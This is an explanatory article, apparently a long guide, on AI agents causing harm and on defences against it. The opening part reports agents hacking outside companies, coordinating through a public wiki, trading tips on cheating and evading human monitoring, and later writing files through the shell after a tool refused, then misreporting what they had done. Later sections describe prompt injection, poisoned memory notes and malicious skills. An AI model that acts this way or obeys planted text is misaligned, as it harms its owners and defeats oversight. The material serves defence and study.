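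Many of the tasks may have had no answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

Most of the agents already had the text they needed to pass. But they had read about the test online and concluded that the text alone would not count, so they spent days looking for more. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not have this extra requirement, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

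The agents also influenced one another. They were supposed to work separately but found ways to leave each other messages, and some began to pursue goals that other agents had set. One agent paused after writing that the task did not cover harm to outside systems, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it has tightened its controls. Critics point to how long it took to notice the intrusion. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 19 July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen unauthorised messages between agents in late May, but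 the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand what the messages meant. An academic quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* concludes that evaluators must examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, because no single output would have revealed the danger.

Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits there. They exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitoring. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

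OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before it said anything in public, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. It responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that its own practices needed to expand. In September it disclosed six more incidents under a new scheme (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed another four, and it rated two of the new incidents "critical". Those two had also taken months to come out, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

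### Sorting the causes

These cases differ more than the common description of them all as agents "going rogue" suggests. The table sorts the better-documented ones by five possible causes. Only the entries for the Claude cases are supported by experiments; the others are judgements from the published accounts.

| Incident | Misread environment | Excess permission | Vague instructions | Pressure to finish | Hostile input |
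|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash wipes its mail client | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Ash starts endless scripts | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ash obeys a false owner | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Lemkin's database | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Yue's inbox | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the wrong company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
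| Medicare portal | No sign of it | Partly | Unknown | Probably | No |
| Hugging Face | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | From other agents |

Excess permission appears in nearly every row, but this is less informative than it looks. An agent can only damage what it can reach, so almost any incident will seem in hindsight to involve too much access. Yue's agent needed permission to delete mail to do its job. The Medicare agent needed web access, and a flaw in the portal let it exceed its permissions.

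Hostile input came mostly in laboratory studies, where people had joined to provide it. In the break-ins outside the laboratory, the agent was the only attacker. The pressure to finish came from the task or from training that had rewarded persistence, whereas Ash gave in to pressure from a person in the conversation.

The case of Yue's inbox does not fit the table well. Her agent had clear instructions and understood its surroundings well enough, but the one sentence that mattered dropped out of its context window. The scope reminder that lost its effect within three turns is a related problem, although it was still in the context window.

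### How often does this happen?

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The three incidents it disclosed in July consisted of six runs, which it found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. The scan missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

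When Anthropic recreated an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They always stated first, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figure may not apply to real systems. Still, the behaviour seems to be rare because agents are rarely in this situation, which will become more common if more of them work for long periods on tasks they cannot complete.

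OpenAI's figures have a similar gap. AI News reports that a monitoring system for the company's internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of runs over about five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because employees were testing the system. None reached the highest level. But the Hugging Face break-in happened in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs.

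METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. An initial scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did.

No comparable figures exist for people who run agents at home or in a small business. The companies can search their own transcripts, but an OpenClaw agent's records are on its owner's disk. Lemkin and Yue both had large audiences, and their data losses made good stories. Someone whose agent deletes a folder of invoices will probably restore it from a backup, if there is one, without publicizing the loss.

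## How can someone else's text take over an agent's access?

Most of the incidents outside the laboratory involved no attacker. But an attacker would not need an agent's password to misuse its access, because a few sentences in something the agent reads can be enough.

In a prompt injection attack, the model wrongly treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text along with everything else. If the attack works, the agent sends the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to pick a victim.

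### One channel, one authority

Ordinary software mostly keeps instructions and data apart. If a customer writes "delete all orders" in a review on a shop's website, nginx serves the text and no orders are deleted, because no program runs a review as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It reads the review in the same context window as the owner's request, and its tool calls run with the user's full authority. Li and colleagues point out that an operating system runs untrusted programs with fewer privileges than the kernel, but an agent has no lower privilege level for untrusted text. They say this is because operating systems treat any running program as possibly hostile, while agent developers have treated the model as a cooperative component.

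Harnesses label the parts of the input, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's output. But training only makes a model tend to do this, and it seems to work less well for text that arrives through tools. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and other outside material.

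Strangers' text also turns up in places that look private. A web server's log normally records the addresses that visitors request, so an agent reading the shop's own log is reading text that anyone on the internet could have written.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

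The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using authority that the attacker lacks. It had one authority from the user and another from the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. The programmers added a system call that let it choose. If it then tried to write debugging output with the user's authority, the write would fail if the user had no right to the file.

The shop's agent is in the compiler's position. A stranger who emails the shop can't issue refunds, but the agent can if it holds the payment company's key. The remedy is harder to apply to the agent, because the compiler's programmers knew which part of the code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, while a model's tool call depends on everything in its context window.

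*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds two more differences. The malicious request is buried in a document or a tool's reply instead of arriving as an explicit command, and authority passes through a chain of people, harnesses, sub-agents and outside services. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can check the credential but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents in the coding agents they tested inherit their parent's permissions, which makes this kind of error easier.

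*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which the agent's own user lacks a permission that the agent has. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to look up the salaries. This is closer to Hardy's story, where the attacker was the compiler's user. In the broader sense, the attacker can be anyone whose text the agent reads.

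### Web pages, folders and skills

An attacker who puts text in a web page or an email has to wait until an agent comes across it during a task. Attackers can also put the text where the harness loads it automatically.

Many coding agents look for an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, in the folder where they start, and treat its contents as standing instructions. This is convenient in the owner's own project but dangerous in a folder that other people can write to. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, reports a malicious instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine, where websites can save files. The firm says it stopped the agent from installing malware and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. It sells protection against such attacks, so its account needs independent confirmation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect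 Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that planted text can hijack coding agents. It reports tests with text planted in places such as configuration files and code comments, and some of the attacks succeeded.

Skills and add-on tools come with text as well as code. *PhantomSkill* (2026) explains that agents usually see only a skill's name and description at first, and read the full instructions when they need them. The description can therefore influence the model even if the agent never uses the skill, and the same is true of tool descriptions. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) notes that a skill's instructions and metadata also shape what the agent does, so someone who inspects only the scripts may miss an attack.

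Most known malicious skills are cruder than this. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 from ClawHub, a public collection of skills for OpenClaw, and found that 609 delivered ordinary malware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) attributes 54.1% of the malicious skills in its data to a single actor who imitated well-known brands.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey that confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills, about one in 630. It also cites a count by the technology company Cisco of more than 800 in ClawHub, roughly one in five. Both could be right, since they cover different collections and one campaign can upload hundreds of copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, counted republished copies separately, and warned that its figure would be out of date by publication. For an owner,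 where a particular skill comes from matters more than the average.

### Attacks that outlast the conversation

An injected instruction in a web page normally stops influencing an agent once the page is no longer in the context window, but an agent with lasting memory can save the instruction and be influenced by it later.

Suppose the shop's agent reads a hidden instruction on a supplier's page and adds the line "Invoices from this supplier need no approval" to `MEMORY.md`. The next morning, the harness loads that line into the model's input alongside the owner's real preferences. The page is no longer in the input, and nothing in the note shows that it came from a stranger. This is memory poisoning, which Li and colleagues compare to tampering with a data store that has no protection against changes.

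Saved conversations have the same weakness. Li and colleagues added a forged record to the transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When they resumed the sessions, all three agents loaded the record as a message from the user. An attacker would first need a way to write to those files. The experiment shows that the agents don't check the records, but it doesn't show how often anyone could exploit this.

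Each regular check is another chance for a poisoned note to cause harm. If each of an OpenClaw agent's 48 daily checks had an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within a day would be about 38%. Real checks are not independent, because the same model reads the same text each time, but this may not make the owner safer. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models in their study, at least half worked again on the same model.

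If injected text gets the agent to create a scheduled job, the job can keep running without the agent reading the text again, even after the original email is deleted. It may run under an "Always allow" that the owner granted months earlier for something else. Some malicious skills try to survive removal in a similar way. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills that *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorted by purpose, two planted further hidden skills. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill with a script that rewrites the agent's own prompt so that the agent treats spreading the skill as part of its job.

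An owner who discovers an injection therefore has to check the agent's notes, schedule, skills and settings as well as the message that started it. Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute, since its answer may depend on notes the attacker changed.

### How often do attacks succeed?

The largest public test so far is a competition by Dziemian and colleagues with $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from late 2025. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write part of one email, file, web page or tool result. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and gave the user a final reply with no sign of it.

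Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and at least some attacks worked on every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main results, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using specialised tools, the most vulnerable type, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

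A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The attacks that beat the strongest model transferred best to other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

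Attackers in the competition had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation and knowing exactly which action they needed from the agent. But attacker and agent had only one turn each, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several messages or are stored in the agent's memory and take effect later.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned attacks from its contests into a fixed benchmark. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results on nearly identical sets of about 1,800 attacks, with OpenAI's appearing in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table gives the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

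| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

This is rapid progress, but a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September the figure was 4.8%, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

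Attackers that learn succeed far more often. Gray Swan trained automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and gave them 200 attempts at each. The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's extra filters against injection.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
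| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because it practised on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts. Anthropic's software passes requests that might involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the product was much more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 alone.

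No type of task is reliably safe. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test. On a graphical screen, without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, as did 78.6% of attackers who were allowed 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have been enough to raise the success rate above 80%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In September, attackers succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 on a graphical screen, but coding had become the weak point.

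Models from smaller developers can be much easier to hijack. *IterInject* (2026) tested four Chinese models on 248 cases each, using an automated attack that revises its text after each failure. The attack succeeded in 86 cases against GLM-5.1, 150 against MiniMax-M2.7, 162 against Qwen3.5-27B and 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

OpenAI ran the test closest to the shop's situation on its "dots", always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra to handle email and recurring work. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, and all 2,638 attempts in which the attacker kept refining one email also failed. These results are encouraging, but with only 100 runs, the true chance of a successful attack could still be as high as about 4% per run. The attacks also came from a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training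 its models, so Astra may have been trained against similar attacks. Human testers did find weaknesses, but exploiting most of them required elaborate preparation or depended on the owner having given the agent very broad freedom.

### Whose fault is it?

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a dispute between the security firm Adversa AI and GitHub, which makes the coding agent Copilot CLI. In Adversa's test, the agent was running without stopping for approval when it read a web page with hidden instructions. A file of passwords reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later. GitHub declined to call this a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Adversa found that one model carried out the attack in half of its attempts while two others refused, and objects that, on the automatic setting, the user "does not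 choose, and does not see" which model is running.

Forever Security, which also sells protection, agrees with part of GitHub's argument. It says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys an instruction file is working as designed. But in its example, a website put the file in the folder, and the user did not choose to trust anything.

GitHub has a point about unattended use, which is a choice with a known risk, but as a general rule it expects too much of users. Untrusted content includes nearly everything that makes an agent useful, such as email, web pages and other people's code. The owner can't see hidden text, can't predict which text a model will obey, and may not notice afterwards that it obeyed. Dziemian and colleagues add that the records of an agent's tool calls are usually too long for a person to check. Dziemian's co-authors include staff of OpenAI,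 Anthropic and Meta, so at least some people at the companies that build these models treat resistance to injection as partly the developer's job.

Hardy also asked who was to blame for the lost billing records. He could not fault the code that wrote the debugging output, because it was correct when written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. By that reasoning, much of the responsibility lies with whoever combines strangers' text and valuable access in one program. The shop's owner does this by giving an agent both the inbox and the payment key, and a vendor does it by shipping an agent that runs under its user's account by default.

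## Which protections limit the harm?

An owner who gives an agent an inbox and a payment key can limit what the agent can do after reading strangers' emails, even though the owner can't control what those emails say. Operating systems have restricted untrusted programs for about fifty years, so they are an obvious place to look for protections.

Li and colleagues made a checklist of 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems, ranging from file permissions to clocks, and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. Starting from textbooks instead of known attacks helped them notice what agents lack. For example, existing lists of attacks on agents have no category for time, but the textbooks cover the system clock, which led Li and colleagues to test agents with a false clock.

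### A checklist of 116 mechanisms

The comparison only makes sense if an agent does an operating system's job. For Li and colleagues, that means allocating the host's resources, controlling access to them through tool calls, and keeping state between sessions. A program that calls tools but forgets everything afterwards meets only the access criterion. Even a coding agent meets that criterion only loosely, because a script it has started reaches files through the kernel without any further tool calls.

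Li and colleagues gave each mechanism one of four main verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works much as it does in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids | A file tool that checks paths when the shell does not | 26 |
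| Missing | They found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists but behaves differently | Resuming a session, which restores text but not running programs | 14 |

These add up to 116. Nine mechanisms also have a fifth label, "novel", for problems that operating systems never had, such as tokens, a computing resource that costs money with each use. The table already includes six of the nine as missing, two as mutated and one as degraded.

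Agent systems have adopted far more of operating systems' functions than of their protections. Of the 11 mechanisms that have the same structure in both, only four are protections: separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks (code that the harness runs before a tool call). All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host. Inside that boundary, an action prompted by a stranger's email can have the same authority as one the owner requested.

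The total of 65 is only a rough measure of danger. It counts a missing debugger the same as a missing audit log, and it counts some gaps twice. For example, control groups, a Linux feature that limits how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use, appear under both isolation and resource accounting.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

Li and colleagues separate real protections from apparent ones using three tests from a 1972 report that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a resource. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible for the program it checks to alter, and small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

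Suppose an owner tells an agent never to delete mail without permission. If the rule exists only in the prompt, it fails all three tests. The model can still call the delete tool, because no other software checks the rule. The rule shares the context window with strangers' emails, which may override it. The harness may also drop it from a summary, as happened to Summer Yue. Nobody can verify the rule, because its effect depends on a neural network that people cannot fully inspect. Training a model to give the owner's instructions priority makes obedience more likely, but Li and colleagues judge that this still fails two tests and only partly passes the one about bypassing.

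If the mail provider enforces the same rule, its server rejects the deletion whatever the model outputs.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 cases, and the instruction had dropped out of the context window in 28, with some reports counted in both groups. Public reports can't show how often this happens, but they confirm that Yue's experience was not unique.

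Rules in a prompt are still useful for preferences that ordinary software can't check. An owner who writes "keep anything sentimental" has to rely on the model's judgement, because a mail server can't check whether a message is sentimental.

### Thirteen experiments on three agents

Documentation often doesn't show whether code or only a prompt enforces a limit, so Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions, with five runs for each condition.

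The experiments covered 25 of the 116 mechanisms. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 and made it more precise for seven. The verdicts for the other two changed from missing to degraded, because the agents did have an identifier for each task and a label for the sender of each message, but neither was reliable.

The most important gap is that the agents check access in individual tools instead of for the whole process. One agent's file tool refused to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with the real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. It did this to finish its task, without anyone attacking the agent. Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of loophole in 77 of their 290 reports.

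Some products use a second model to approve or reject an agent's actions. Li and colleagues gave two such monitors five kinds of faulty reply, including an empty one and a dropped connection, and the action stayed blocked in all ten cases. When the monitors worked normally, they approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. But a monitor has to read text the agent produced, so a hijacked agent could try to persuade it. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this would work.

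Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysing documents and designs, without an experiment or a published test. The experiments used one model and specific versions of three products, all running without a person present. If the 84 verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did, about seven would change, and at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. They report no attack success rates, so their work shows where a boundary is weak but not how often an attacker would get through.

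### Limiting what an agent can reach

Suppose the shop's owner wants an agent to tidy a personal mailbox and a documents folder. The agent should label and archive emails, delete old newsletters, and sort files into subfolders, but it might also delete something valuable or send something private to a stranger.

The owner can start by creating a separate user account for the agent, with access to the documents folder and little else. This applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the rights its task requires. If the agent tries to open a tax return in another folder, the kernel blocks it, whether the agent uses a file tool or a shell command. A separate account also helps protect passwords that the owner's other programs keep in environment variables, because Linux normally lets a process read the environment variables of other processes under the same account.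 But the agent can still damage anything in the documents folder.

Mac owners can easily bypass most of the system's privacy protections by granting an app Full Disk Access, a permission that exists so that backup programs can work. In October 2026 Apple warned that some developers were using it in ways that could expose files, emails, messages and browsing history. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, reports that Apple planned to require explicit action from users before an app could get this permission, citing growing risks from more capable agents. Apple wanted users to "clearly understand these risks before granting such access", but had not explained how the controls would work or when they would arrive. In November, Dent (2026), in *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, reported that Apple was taking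 steps to limit agents' access to the disk. An agent that sorts one folder doesn't need Full Disk Access, and a clearer warning may stop some owners from granting it by habit, but the warning can't help much once they have granted it.

A sandbox can hide the rest of the computer, including other programs, from the agent, and the owner can discard the sandbox after the job. This helps if the agent opens a malicious attachment. But the sandbox has to contain the documents the agent needs for the job, so the agent can still delete or leak them. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too permissive about the files inside it.

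The owner can also use a firewall to let the agent's account contact only the mail provider and the company that runs the model. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in a newsletter to upload a bank statement to an attacker's website, the upload fails. The firewall has to cover every process that the agent starts, because Li and colleagues found that shell commands could reach machines that some agents' own web tools refused to contact. The firewall doesn't stop the agent from emailing the statement to the attacker, since that message goes through the permitted mail provider.

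The mailbox is on another company's computers, so the agent's access depends on its credential. Gmail, for example, has a permission that lets an agent read mail, label it and move it to the trash, but not delete it permanently. The same permission also lets the agent send mail. To prevent that, the owner can put a small program between the agent and Gmail that offers only labelling, archiving and moving to trash. This program has to run under a different account from the agent, or the agent could read the program's credential and contact Gmail directly.

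Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. An access token that expires after an hour is useless the next day, but many programs also store a longer-lasting token for obtaining new ones. If the agent can read both, the short expiry gives little protection. Even an hour is long enough to copy or delete thousands of emails.

### Undoing mistakes

Zhong and colleagues could judge how recoverable the damage was in some of the 207 reports of actual harm or a working attack. Of the cases they could judge, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

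An owner can take a snapshot of the documents folder before each run and keep it where the agent's account can't delete it. Git is only a partial solution because it tracks only selected files and keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent may be able to erase. Restoring a snapshot of the whole disk would also undo any work the owner did after it was taken.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to avoid these problems. It works in four steps:

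1. The agent's commands run as usual, but YoloFS stores their changes separately and leaves the real files untouched.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
3. If a change looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the record of the abandoned attempt.
4. At the end, the owner reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

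YoloFS provides the "rollback without amnesia" that Ke wanted, but only for files. It can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so the agent needs the owner's permission to open files in sensitive places.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the remaining three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder. The user could still have rejected these changes during the final review, but the test involved no people, so it doesn't show whether users would have noticed them.

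Mail providers offer a simpler version of this protection. Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, so if an agent can't empty the trash, its owner has a month to find a mistaken deletion, but there is no similar period for sent emails.

### Spending limits and logs

The agents that Li and colleagues studied set no budget for tokens. The owner can set one with the company that runs the model, where the agent can't change it. This prevents a large bill if the agent gets stuck in a loop overnight, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that use few tokens, such as a command to delete every document. A limit on actions would help more with those. If the program between the agent and Gmail let the agent trash only 50 messages an hour, an owner who checked after two hours would have at most 100 to restore.

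A log helps the owner find out what happened when the agent doesn't report it, though a log alone doesn't prevent harm. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% and made false statements about what had happened in 11%. In most of the rest, it recognised the harm and apologised.

The agent's transcript isn't fully reliable either, because the agent may be able to edit it. Li and colleagues recommend recording every tool call in a log outside the agent that software can add to but not change. They also recommend linking each action to the text that caused it, which no agent they studied does. With such a link, the owner could discover that the agent put a missing contract in the trash because of one sentence in a newsletter.

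### Does asking the owner help?

Many agents ask their owner for approval before risky actions. The owner can then stop a mistake, but only if they understand the request and are still paying attention after seeing many others.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this question with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages, deleting files and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned work.

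One group approved or rejected every action. A model automatically reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who set standing rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each action individually, and 14.5 points fewer than the automatic reviewer, even though they set the rules before any pressure to finish. Most participants had avoided a firm decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time.

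No method stopped excessive actions very well. With standing rules, about 60% went ahead, based on 245 excessive actions faced by 35 people (140 rules at four each). The reported differences imply rates of roughly 40% with individual approval and 46% with automatic review. Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature made standing rules weaker. An 18-action day is also too short to show the fatigue that might build up over months.

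Programmers have similar difficulties. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 80 cases involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what a command would do. Approving a routine-looking prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets whatever code is in that file run.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Whether they let an agent act depended on the action's risk, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running, but time pressure and trust also affected how closely they checked. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue. This is a good reason not to offer "Always allow" after someone has clicked "Allow" ten times.

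*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have replaced constant approval with closer monitoring rather than given up supervision. Such monitoring is of little use when an agent tidies a mailbox overnight while the user is asleep.

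For the mailbox, "never delete permanently" is a better rule than "ask before deleting permanently" because it doesn't rely on the owner to make the right decision every time.

### Turning it off completely

Closing the chat window may leave an agent's background processes and scheduled jobs running. If the owner of the mailbox sees emails disappearing, a full shutdown has several steps:

1. Cancel the agent's access on the mail provider's website. The owner can usually do this from a phone, even if the computer is at home.
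2. Stop the harness, and disable the service that restarts it after a crash or reboot.
3. End every remaining process under the agent's account. A separate account makes these easy to find, even when the harness has lost track of them.
4. Delete the agent's scheduled jobs, both in the harness and in the operating system.
5. Check the mailbox for filters and forwarding rules. If the agent created a rule that forwards invoices to another address, the mail provider will keep following it after the agent has gone.
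6. Cancel the agent's key for the model and any other credentials it could read.

If an injection caused the problem, the owner also has to clean up the agent's notes, skills and settings before starting it again. A shutdown doesn't affect a copy of the agent that has its own credentials and runs on another machine.

### Protection beneath the agent or inside it?

Few owners will set up all of these measures, so researchers want to build more of them into the software. Some are working on a new operating system for agents to run on, while Li and colleagues want to add the missing protections to the agents themselves.

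Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) proposed AIOS, an early version of the first approach, in *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps*. In their design, the language model corresponds to the kernel, the context window to memory, external storage to files, and agents to applications. They suggested borrowing other ideas from operating systems, such as better memory management, standard ways for agents to communicate, and security checks on outside tools and agent applications.

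Anderson's tests show a weakness in using a language model as the kernel. Every other program has to trust the kernel, but a language model is hard to verify and can take instructions from a stranger's email. According to Li and colleagues, AIOS later became a kernel that schedules resources for agents. Other projects, including Quine, use the protections that existing operating systems provide for processes.

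Li and colleagues instead treat the harness as the operating system and the model as its processor. Their top priorities are a way to undo multi-step tasks and a log the agent can't alter. Their next priorities are limits on resources, lower authority for untrusted text, and checks on saved notes and sessions. They insist that all of these must work outside the model.

In the mailbox example, a system beneath the agent can block access to a tax return however the agent tries to open it, even from inside a script that the harness can't trace. But it can't determine whether the agent is trying to forward a bank statement because its owner asked or because a newsletter contained a hidden instruction. The harness can identify which text came from an email, so it could enforce a rule that emails alone can never authorise sending a file. Li and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, partly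 because the model mixes all its input before it produces a tool call.

YoloFS runs in the Linux kernel, beneath the harness, but gives the agent a kind of rollback that Li and colleagues say is missing inside it. Where a protection sits in the stack matters less to an owner than whether every relevant action has to pass through it.

### What the limits cost

People give agents broad access because it is useful, and each restriction takes some of that usefulness away.

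| Limit on the tidying agent | What the owner loses |
|---|---|
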